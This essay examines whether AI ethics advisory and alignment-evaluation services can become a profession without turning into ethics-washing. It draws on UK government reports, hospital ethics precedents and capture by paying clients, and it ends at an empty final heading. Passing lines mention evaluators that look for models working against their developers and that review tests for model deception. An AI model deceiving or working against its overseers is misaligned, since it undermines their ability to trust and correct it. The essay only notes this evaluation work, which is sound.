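# Can AI ethics advisory services be professionalized without becoming ethics-washing?

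## Who gives ethics advice on AI, and what the terms mean

AI ethics advisory services give organizations outside advice on the ethics of developing and using AI. The adviser may be a paid firm, an appointed board or a single person. The client may be a hospital choosing diagnostic software, an employer that screens job applicants with an algorithm, or a company that trains large AI models. Alignment consulting is a related service, mainly for companies that train such models, in which outsiders test whether a model behaves as its developer intends and whether the safeguards around it work.

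Nobody needs a qualification to enter either trade. In June 2026 the British trade association techUK described a field with no agreed competency framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The British government wants to change this, and has convened a group of organizations under BCS, the country's chartered institute for IT, to work towards a recognized profession. Professionalization here means giving an occupation shared standards, training, tests of competence, a code of conduct and a body that upholds them. The worry is that a credential could make things worse, because a company might display a certified adviser the way it now displays a list of principles, without changing how it makes decisions. This is usually called ethics-washing. Whether the occupation can professionalize without it depends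 a good deal on who the advisers are and who pays them.

### The providers

The simplest arrangement is an advisory board, for which a company picks outside experts, often academics or clinicians, to meet and comment. The company pays any fees, sets the agenda and can dissolve the board. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a Global Physician Network. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists both as groups that help guide the company's work on mental health. A board gives its opinions mostly in private and may publish as far as its terms of appointment allow.

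Consultancies and accounting firms sell advice on AI ethics to managers or company directors. The client pays, usually by the project, and receives policies, risk assessments, staff training or the design of an internal review process. The report normally belongs to the client, and outsiders seldom see it. Several of these firms also sell audits, a closely related business. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) advises company directors on overseeing AI. Duggan is a risk consulting partner at the accounting firm EY, which filed the piece under assurance, its auditing business.

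Much of bias auditors' work comes from legislation. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get regular bias audits. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 people who work in or know the field, identifies that law and the European Union's AI Act as sources of demand. The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who provides figures on how often the tool favours people of one sex or ethnic group over another. The employer posts a summary, but the auditor has no separate duty to disclose anything.

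Alignment evaluators work for AI developers under much more detailed contracts. They include METR, a nonprofit whose measurements include the length of tasks a model can finish by itself, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the result. Not every evaluator relies on fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which presumably makes it less dependent on any one contract.

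Publication is the harder issue. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors must get written approval before publishing any paper. Their findings and the terms of the agreement both count as OpenAI's confidential information, so they would need permission even to explain what they could not say. Some later agreements are less restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months, with an agreed right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets METR publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*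 (2026).

Individual ethicists also give advice on AI. Some freelance, but many are employees rather than outsiders, and their employer decides whether anyone else reads what they write. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, describes their job as making sure that an employer's use of AI fits the law and the organization's own code of conduct, often by auditing the tools. It cites a 2025 study that counted more than 100,000 job postings a year in which employers asked for expertise in AI ethics. Most of those jobs are probably not for full-time ethicists, since an employer can ask for the expertise as one skill among several. Universities have responded to the demand. San Francisco State, for example, has offered a graduate certificate in ethical AI since 2019.

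### How large the market is

The most useful official figures are British, and they cover more than ethics advice. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts "AI assurance", which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. This includes testing software and compliance checks as well as advice. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy.

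The total of 524 firms overstates the size of the independent part of the market. Only 84 were specialists, most of them small. Another 182 were diversified companies that sell assurance among other things. The largest group, 225 firms, were AI developers, and 33 more were companies that assure the AI they use themselves. So just under half of the "assurance market" consisted of businesses that build or deploy AI. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) confusingly gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same research, while its foreword repeats the 524.

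Growth looks real, at least among specialists, since a 2023 government study found only 17 of them. The forecasts are less certain, and each should be quoted with its assumption. In 2024, DSIT's estimate for 2035 was £6.53 billion, assuming that the growth of the previous five years continues. Less than a year later, the figure was £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to AI adoption come down.

### Advising and assessing

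Advising means helping someone decide, while assessing means judging something against a standard. Suppose a hospital is considering software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. An adviser might help the staff see that the software shortens the average wait but makes more mistakes about elderly patients, and then leave the choice to them. An assessor would report whether the software meets a stated requirement, for example that error rates for old and young patients must differ by no more than two percentage points.

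Advice and assessment call for different rules. Clients have to speak frankly to get good advice, so there is a reasonable case for keeping it confidential. An assessment has little value unless people other than the client can rely on it, which is hard if they never see the report. It is a problem when one firm does both for the same client, because a consultant who designed a company's review process is badly placed to assess it.

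In practice the work often mixes the two. DSIT separated British suppliers' consulting, advice and training from their technical tools for testing systems, but the research laboratory Transluce has agreed to a project that fits neither category neatly. Its staff are to spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights to the company and to the public. OpenAI may treat these as advice on how to test better, while the public will read them as a judgement on the tests.

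Assessments also differ in how closely the assessor is tied to the company being assessed. Groves and colleagues call an assessment first-party when a company checks its own product, second-party when an outsider does so under contract to the company, and third-party when the outsider has no contract with it. A government might appoint a third-party assessor, for example. By this definition, much of what the industry calls third-party work is second-party work. OpenAI uses the term "third party assessments", but its assessors sign agreements that call them "Supplier". An evaluator who signs the agreement but declines the fee is still a second party, because the developer still controls access and publication.

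Groves and colleagues grant that the line is not always clear in practice, and that people use "independent audit" for both. DSIT reports that assurance firms told the British government they struggle to get the information they need even from paying clients, partly because clients fear exposing commercial secrets. An outsider with no contract will usually see even less, unless a law compels the company to give access.

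### Certification, accreditation and licensure

Gas fitting in Britain illustrates the difference between certification, accreditation and licensure, which are often confused. Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or system meets a standard, such as the certificate of competence a gas fitter receives after passing tests. Accreditation is a check on the certifier. UKAS, the national accreditation body, checks that the organization issuing the certificates tests people competently and impartially. Licensure is legal permission to do the work, and only people on the Gas Safe Register may fit gas appliances for a living. Householders benefit from all three even if they have never heard of UKAS, and a fitter can be struck off the register if a boiler leaks.

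For advice on AI, the bottom layer is patchy. Certificates exist, including one in AI governance from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, but DSIT found their quality hard to establish, and no UKAS-accredited body issued any of them. UKAS was running a pilot to accredit organizations that certify companies' AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company organizes its handling of AI but doesn't assess the competence of its ethics adviser. As for licensure, DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It preferred to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, then build a certification or registration scheme on them. A year after the roadmap, work on both was still under way, according to techUK's *One year on*.

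### What counts as ethics-washing

The term "ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". Ben Wagner helped to establish it in 2018 with an essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, used it to criticize the guidelines his own group had produced. Drawing on Elettra Bietti's 2020 account among others, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, define ethics-washing as what occurs when ethics becomes an asset for a company's reputation and stops being a binding constraint. The company still publishes its values, but product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what it does.

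Wilfley and colleagues reviewed 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found some form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them, or 3.8%. In 2024 the word appeared seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The difference in vocabulary is striking, but it is weak evidence about conduct, because a company may accept real limits or none however often it uses the word "ethics".

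Motive is not much better as a test. DSIT's economic analysis suggested that most buyers of AI assurance want to reduce risks to their reputation, which sounds damning until one remembers that people also fix dangerous stairs for fear of a lawsuit. If the definition turns on whether ethics constrains decisions, then the thing to examine is what happened around the advice. Four questions cover most of it:

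- What could the adviser see? An adviser who knows only what the client chose to show can honestly approve something harmful. In November 2026, for example, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access on offer looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
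- Could the adviser publish, including when the findings were unwelcome, and without the client's approval?
- Did a decision change? A delayed launch or an abandoned product counts for more than a revised document.
- What did the organization tell the public about the advice, and did that match what the adviser had actually done and found?

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose inner parameters anyone can download and modify, is a documented case of outside advice on AI. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to behave as badly as possible, to estimate how much it could help an attacker with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks and showed them results and details of the retraining. Under its general terms, OpenAI had the right to approve what assessors published. Their comments changed the final procedure,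 and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This was a fairly good arrangement, but the account is OpenAI's own, and the change it reports was to a test. Nothing in it suggests that the reviewers could have stopped the release.

### The precedent in hospitals

Hospitals have been through much of this already. Clinical ethics consultation is a service, from one person or a group, that helps patients, families and staff when values conflict in a patient's care, such as over whether to keep treating someone who can no longer speak for herself. Historians of the field usually begin with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey who lay unconscious on a respirator that her father wanted doctors to switch off. In 1976, the state's Supreme Court allowed doctors to withdraw the respirator if they saw no reasonable possibility that she would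 regain awareness and a hospital ethics committee agreed. Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, describe the ruling more broadly than the order itself, writing that it directed hospitals to set up ethics committees so that hard cases need not reach the courts. The ruling did give such committees a legal role, and other hospitals took notice.

In 1983 only about 1% of American hospitals reported having an ethics committee, but by 1998 more than 90% had created one, according to *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation* (Leslie, Cherry and colleagues, 2016). Leslie and colleagues credit part of the growth to the Joint Commission, the body that accredits most American hospitals, which from 1992 required each of them to have a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical conflicts in patient care. Both percentages count committees, and a committee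 can exist without advising on many cases. Wasserman and colleagues point out that the Joint Commission has never specifically required a consultation service, although larger hospitals typically meet the rule by running one. The rule also did not specify who should do the work. Doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains took it on, along with some lawyers, theologians and philosophers. A national credential for them, the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C), arrived only in 2018.

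## The case for building a profession

American hospitals set up ethics committees decades before anyone could earn a certificate for advising in them. People who want to make AI ethics advice a profession hope to move faster, and they have several arguments for doing so. Some of these arguments require only a trustworthy certificate, while others hold only if the law bars uncertified people from practicing, which is a much bigger step.

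### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The most common argument starts from the fact that clients usually can't judge how thorough a review was. A company hires reviewers to check its hiring software partly because it can't judge such work itself. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of hidden quality in AI systems. "Credence attributes", such as whether a tool treats men and women alike, show up only over many observations. "Potemkin attributes", such as how extensively the developer tested the tool, can't be seen without inside information. The thoroughness of an ethics review is hidden in much the same way, because the client reads the report but doesn't see what the reviewers skipped.

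When clients can't tell careful ethics reviews from superficial ones, the careful ones can disappear from the market. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewing firm £40,000 and is worth £60,000 to the client, while a superficial one costs £10,000 and is worth £15,000. If half the firms are careful, a client who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £37,500. Careful firms lose money at that price, so they leave or start cutting corners. Clients then realize that only superficial reviews remain and refuse to pay more than £15,000. Nobody can sell a careful review any more, even though each one would have left the firm and the client £20,000 better off between them. A certificate that only careful firms could obtain would bring them back, even if it added several thousand pounds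 to the cost of each review.

With the same figures, the market avoids collapse as long as careful firms make up more than about 56% of it, because the average value then stays above £40,000. Advocates tend to assume that the share of careful firms in AI assurance is below that sort of threshold. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut. DSIT concluded only that the quality of assurance sold in Britain is unclear. The number of British specialists is growing rapidly, which doesn't suggest a collapsing market, though nobody knows how many of them are careful.

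There is some evidence that certificates can be informative. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to apply. The lemons model also depends on clients wanting a careful review. A company that wants a clean report for its website may prefer the £10,000 version, and then a certificate helps only if a regulator or a large customer requires it.

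### People who never chose the adviser

The second argument is for requiring a minimum level of competence from reviewers, whatever the client prefers. This would protect job applicants and patients, who don't hire the reviewer and can't choose a better one. Even a well-informed client might settle for less scrutiny than these people would want. Groves and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cancer in scans and misses it in older women. A reviewer who knows statistics but little medicine might never test for that.

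In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. A competent reviewer should notice when a tool measures the wrong thing.

Setting a minimum standard is harder than arguing for one. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know and found that they must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and few are useful in practice. Groves and colleagues warn that a general certificate could even do harm if its holder took it as proof of competence in a specialized field such as medicine.

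### Grounds to refuse

A third argument concerns what happens when an adviser or engineer objects. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai make this argument by analogy with medicine in *The social dilemma in AI development* (2021). In their example, developers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it might make it perform worse. Their managers are indifferent and may threaten to replace the developers. Society would do best if every developer refused to continue, but a developer who refuses alone loses the job and changes nothing. Companies face a similar problem, since a scrupulous one may lose out to its competitors. Putting ethicists on the development team doesn't help much, because they are employees too.

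Strümke and colleagues argue that medicine has largely solved the problem of employers replacing people who object to unethical work. Doctors share a public code, which their associations have revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a doctor who refuses to break it can expect the next doctor to refuse as well. Strümke and colleagues would therefore make AI development a single licensed profession. Anyone developing medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence, which they could lose for unethical work, and a national body would keep the register and write the code. An employer could still dismiss a developer who objected, but would gain little because the replacement would have to follow the same code.

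The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the evidence from medicine is thin. Strümke and colleagues give no figures on how often doctors refuse an instruction or what happens to them afterwards. They concede that the system isn't foolproof and that large technology companies could sponsor the bodies that write the codes, producing a new form of ethics-washing.

More importantly, the argument works only if the code is mandatory. If it is voluntary, a company can replace an adviser who refuses to break it with one who never signed it. Outside advisers are at greater risk because ending a consultant's contract is easier than dismissing an employee. An adviser who resigns can still point to a public code, even a voluntary one, which may worry a client that cares about its reputation.

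A professional body could also discipline its members by striking them off its register. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that regulators should punish certified practitioners who violate professional norms. The body might also bargain with developers over the right to publish. An assessor who objects alone to terms like OpenAI's on publication may lose the work, but a developer would find it hard to replace a whole profession. Competition law limits this kind of bargaining. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers in Virginia was illegal price-fixing, though a common rule on publication looks easier to defend than a common price.

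### Advisers or auditors

Advocates differ over whom to certify. BCS wants AI practitioners in general to register, ideally as chartered professionals. Its deputy president said in September 2026 that the AI industry needs to professionalize (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

Others focus mainly on auditors. In an accord that the White House released in September 2026, large AI companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent review of their work.

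Some people think that only certified auditors can restrain a company. A client can ignore even a well-qualified adviser without anyone outside knowing. An auditor tests the company against a standard that the company didn't write, and the company can fail. If the law or a big customer requires a pass, failing is expensive. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that audits should be compulsory every year from 2027, because companies prepare properly when they know that someone will check.

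In this argument, the restraint comes from the legal or commercial requirement, and the auditor's certificate only makes the result more believable. Raji and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that without a requirement, companies can ignore what an audit finds. They add that companies may co-opt even a well-executed audit, and that this has happened with AI hiring tools. The case for auditors also undervalues advice. An audit checks a product against requirements already written down, and usually does so after the main design choices have been made. An adviser can ask earlier whether to build the product at all.

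### What practitioners want

The best evidence on practitioners' own views is *Going pro?*, which Groves and colleagues wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The researchers conducted 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025, which is too few to represent the industry, and they say that interviewees' incentives may have influenced the answers.

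The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of expertise: technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and an understanding of risk management. They thought any one person was unlikely to have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to a generalist. These views pose a problem for any scheme that certifies individuals.

They disagreed about much else. People from fields such as financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others found it a handy label for clients. Some would adopt imperfect standards now to build momentum, but others feared this would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance. One thought the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate could quickly become outdated. Most wanted a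 government or national accreditation body to back any certificate, but many suggested that their own organization was best placed to issue it.

*Going pro?* makes seven recommendations:

1. Practitioners should work out which skills everyone in assurance needs and which belong to particular fields, such as finance.
2. Certificates should come in separate tracks, so that people can add specialisms over time.
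3. Governments should include AI assurance in their skills programmes.
4. Standards bodies should write specific standards for types of system and use, as well as broad ones.
5. The profession should serve organizations that buy and use AI as well as those that develop it.
6. Standards, certificates and training should show clients how assurance helps their business as well as accountability.
7. The field should develop strong professional norms and an ethical culture alongside its formal rules.

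The sixth will worry anyone who suspects ethics-washing, because assurers would sell their services partly on the benefits to the client. Groves and colleagues reply that a product that fails at its job is often also unsafe, as with the cancer software, so the client's interests and the public's often overlap. They accept that some risks to the public have no obvious bearing on a firm's short-term success.

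They also don't think certification is a "silver bullet". A client who can't judge an adviser may be no better at judging the adviser's certificate, so the lemons problem can reappear among certificates. Experienced practitioners may also not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate would signal that its holder is a beginner.

### The British roadmap

The British government has gone further than most towards acting on these arguments. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It chose individuals for the near term, because certifying a process might suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't yet exist, and there were too few technical standards for accreditation to achieve much. It cited the example of the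 UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for people in that field. DSIT suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature and especially important for independent checks. It also announced £11 million for new assurance methods.

The consortium that DSIT promised began work nine months later, in June 2026. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it will run for an initial year. Its founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and techUK leads an industry advisory group. The consortium is to write the code of ethics and skills framework, and to map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. The map may be the most useful of the three, because an assessor with a recognized list of what to ask for can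 more easily tell the public that a client withheld something.

The first-year tasks do not include a certificate. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities followed a similar order, publishing competencies and a code for hospital ethics consultants before it offered them a credential. Under the roadmap, British advisers so far have a body to write their rules, but that body has no register from which it could remove them.

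### Who gains from a profession

Many of the advocates have something to sell. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and says so in the article. Federal News Network's opinion piece carries the tag of A-LIGN, another audit firm. BABL AI and ForHumanity, which both appear in *Going pro?*, train and certify AI auditors. BSI offers an algorithm auditing service. BCS offers AI courses, and its *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* promotes them on the same page as a poll showing strong public support for professional registration. BCS also says that the government's roadmap reflects its members' long-standing recommendations, and it now leads the consortium. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, since the people who know a trade best usually earn their living from it, but they help explain why so many of the advocates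 see themselves as the natural certifier.

An older objection to professions is that they restrict entry to raise fees. DSIT cited cybersecurity as a warning, because certifying a product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act had more or less given the market for those audits to the Big Four accounting firms.

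This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose certification costs a firm £100,000 a year. That adds £5,000 to the cost of each review at a firm that does 20 a year, and £25,000 at a firm that does four. In the earlier figures, a careful review is worth £20,000 more than it costs before certification, so the smaller firm closes however careful it is.

Advocates have some answers. Groves and colleagues suggest public subsidies, and one of their interviewees proposed a separate layer of certification for newcomers. A voluntary certificate also lets uncertified people compete, which limits how far fees can rise. But Strümke and colleagues want protection for people who refuse, and that protection depends on employers having nobody else to hire. A profession that employers can't replace can also raise its fees. Britain has so far chosen a voluntary code, so its advisers are unlikely to become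 a cartel, but a client who dislikes their advice can still go to someone else.

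## The case that paid ethics advice serves the payer

Some critics think the whole problem is that the client can go elsewhere. Because they blame the commercial relationship, they think a more competent adviser would not help and a credential would only make the client's show of ethics more convincing. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, likens ethics-washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. The more serious argument is that even an honest and able adviser, working on ordinary commercial terms, may end up serving the client's image.

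### Ethicists in hospitals and drug companies

Critics of bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology, made this argument first. In *What Is Medical Ethics Consultation?*, Scofield (2008) observed that hospitals treated ethics consultants as professionals although the field had no code of ethics, accreditation or licensing. Scofield concluded that nobody could ensure the consultants were competent.

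The consultants had also defined their own expertise. Two of the field's own societies set up the task force that produced the 1998 competencies. Scofield quotes the philosopher Susan Sherwin, who warned that professionals gain from "mystifying their particular knowledge and skills" and from making other people depend on them. He also quotes Nancy King, who thought the task force's description of the work failed to explain why only trained people could do it. If King was right, requiring a certificate could keep people out of the job even though no one had shown that they did it worse.

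Part of Scofield's complaint is out of date, since hospital ethicists now have a professional code and a certificate. But the society that represents them created both, so the charge of self-interest still applies. Doctors and lawyers also wrote their own entry rules, but a patient can often tell whether an operation worked, which is harder to do with ethics advice.

The sociologist Charles Bosk asked how ethicists became accepted in hospitals. His essay in Daedalus' *Bioethics and Beyond* (1999) is titled like a classified advertisement, "Professional Ethicist Available: Logical, Secular, Friendly". In *What would you do?* (2008), he draws on 35 years of observing medical care and asks whose interests these newcomers serve. Part of the answer may be that ethicists, unlike licensed doctors, have no right of access to patients. They depend on doctors and managers to invite them, which gives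 them good reason to be friendly.

In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, the philosopher Carl Elliott (2001) discusses bioethicists who consult for drug companies. He argues that some roles require a person to have no financial stake in the outcome, whether or not the money affects their decisions. A police officer who takes cash to overlook speeding has taken a bribe even if he writes the ticket anyway. Judges can earn a salary without this conflict because the litigants don't pay it.

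Thomas Donaldson, who ran the ethics programme at the Wharton business school, compared ethics consultants to accounting firms, which take money from the companies they audit but stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott replies that outsiders can check an accountant's work and may eventually prove that the books are false. Ethicists disagree for respectable reasons and are free to change their minds, so an observer can't easily tell whether an adviser was persuaded or bought. Because misconduct is so hard to detect, fear for one's reputation is a weak restraint.

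Elliott's reply applies less to alignment consulting whose findings others can test. If an evaluator reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack, another laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test. The reply applies more to a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because repeating a test can't show whether that judgement is right.

### The same charge against AI ethics

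Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for governments that can't or won't make rules. He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also asked why the European Commission wanted to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it could simply enforce the Charter. Companies may choose to ignore such guidelines, and people can't go to court over them as they can over a right.

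The expert group that wrote those guidelines became the critics' main example. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of its 52 members came from companies, or 26 counting lobbying associations, and only four were ethicists. Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They ran workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automatic facial recognition. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and the final version uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) reports that Microsoft, which had no seat of its own but belonged to the trade association DigitalEurope, had publicly welcomed the word "concerns" when it appeared in a draft.

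In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) used "ethics-washing" more narrowly, for ethical debates organized to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His account of the group comes from someone who lost the argument. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) supports his account, but Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that didn't make the final text. DigitalEurope's director general, who sat on the group, called its work balanced. Some of the pressure also came from academics, two of whom, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a section on long-term risks stayed in.

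The Commission, not a company, had set up this group, so the case is more about membership than fees. The evidence on delay is ambiguous too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. The five-year gap between the guidelines and the Act fits Metzinger's suspicion, but it also fits the view that the guidelines helped prepare for the law.

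More recent work treats ethics as a matter of reputation. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, list hiring experts and publicizing their work as ways a company can signal a commitment to ethics. They say an ethics office is only a symbol unless it has power, and one requirement for power is that abolishing the office would significantly disrupt the rest of the organization. Few outside advisers would meet this requirement, since a company can usually end a consultant's contract with little effect on its engineers' work.

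OpenAI's use of the word "ethics" doesn't fully fit the reputational account, because the company would presumably use the word more if it were good publicity. Of the 16 web articles in which Wilfley and colleagues found it, 11 used it only once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI may now use "safety" to build its reputation instead.

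Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it naive to think that technology companies have a legitimate interest in ethics, and holds that they typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp projects. Paid advisers can also end up serving a company's interests when it didn't hire them for that purpose.

### How capture works

Paid ethics advice starts to serve the payer when the client chooses the adviser. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, describes "cherry picking", in which a company reads what ethicists have published and approaches one whose views suit it. The ethicist gives an honest opinion and may never learn why the company called. In a 1997 article reposted by the Catholic Education Resource Center, Ruth Shalit described hospital managers making a similar choice among ethicists who were philosophers, physicians,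 lawyers or nurses. Certification doesn't prevent this, because equally qualified ethicists can disagree.

The client also sets the question, so a company can ask how to launch a product responsibly without asking whether to launch it. Even an adviser with a broad remit may have little influence. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on outside research money, describes researchers who chair ethics boards and come to sense that the boards exist mainly for compliance.

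Rasmussen points out that drug companies have to keep their research secret, so nobody might find out if a company paid a consultant for an agreed opinion. Secrecy can also keep honest findings from the public. Elliott recounts how Nancy Olivieri, a researcher in Toronto, became worried about side effects of a drug for thalassemia, a blood disorder. She broke her confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, Apotex, to make her concerns public. Apotex threatened legal action, and her hospital tried to dismiss her.

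An adviser who hopes for more work has a reason to soften the findings. Researchers have tested this effect in experiments with auditors. Elliott gives the example of for-profit research ethics boards, which at the time charged about $1,200 to review the plan for a drug trial. A company that disliked one board's answers could use another. Elliott concedes that nobody had shown these boards to be worse than the volunteer boards in hospitals. Unpaid reviewers can also depend on an institution that needs the money. Elliott had served on a volunteer board at a psychiatric hospital that earned money from trials in which severely ill patients received placebos. After fierce arguments over the trials, the hospital dissolved the board and appointed new members.

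Once the work is done, the client can use the adviser's name. Elliott writes that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". The client can mention in a press release that experts were involved without disclosing what it asked them or what they answered.

Lastly, a professional body needs income. It may charge for membership, exams and courses, and employers often pay those bills. Elliott reports that the American Medical Association planned a $590,000 campaign, to be funded mostly by gifts from drug companies, to teach doctors about the ethical problems of taking such gifts. Funders can also withdraw their support. Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, gave $25,000 a year to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. This was the institute's largest annual corporate donation, and Eli Lilly ended it after the institute's journal published essays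 critical of how doctors prescribe antidepressants.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to sell a companion chatbot for elderly people. Twenty certified ethicists could advise on it, and five of them have argued in print that such products relieve loneliness. The company hires one of the five, who believes what she wrote. It asks her to review the privacy settings and the notice telling users they are talking to a machine. It doesn't ask her whether the chatbot should try to prolong conversations, which is how the company makes money.

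In the trial data, the adviser notices that the heaviest users have started phoning their families less. Her contract forbids her to tell anyone outside the company. She drafts a recommendation to delay the launch, then considers what it could cost her. The work pays £30,000 a year, and she hopes to keep it for three more years. If a harsh report raises her chance of losing that £90,000 from 10% to 50%, it costs her £36,000 on average, more than this year's fee. She decides that the data are ambiguous, which is true, and recommends monitoring instead.

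The company announces that a certified outside ethicist has reviewed the product. It also sends 30 employees on a course run by the body that certified her, and sponsors that body's annual conference. Nobody has lied, and she would pass any reasonable test of competence, but a family that complains about her will be complaining to an organization that earns money from her client.

### What the critics want instead

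Metzinger mainly wants binding law, and he told Klöver and Fanta that Europe needed enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy. Wagner would keep ethical frameworks as long as they don't replace legal rights. His six minimum conditions include independent outside oversight, openness about why decisions were made, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

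Another proposal is to pay for ethics advice with public money. Metzinger wanted the EU to spend 12.5% of its planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network across the continent's universities. If he meant the €20 billion the EU had announced for AI, the share would be €2.5 billion. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) includes a suggestion to tax large technology companies and let governments fund the research centres.

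Public money has its own problems, and the critics' own examples show some of them. Metzinger says that governments also stage ethics debates as a substitute for regulating. Universities aren't reliably independent either. In 2000, a research hospital affiliated with the University of Toronto withdrew a job offer to the psychiatrist David Healy soon after he gave a lecture raising worries about Prozac and suicide. The programme he was to run got 52% of its funding from corporate sources. The hospital denied that Lilly, Prozac's maker, had anything to do with the withdrawal, and Elliott accepts that nobody can know whether it did.

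Outsiders such as journalists, academics and campaign groups don't need a company's invitation, and the company can't fire them, but they usually need a law to get access. Some also need money. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Access Now, one of the few civil society organizations in the EU's expert group, received funding from technology companies, though it had pushed for regulation and red lines.

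### Replies to the critics

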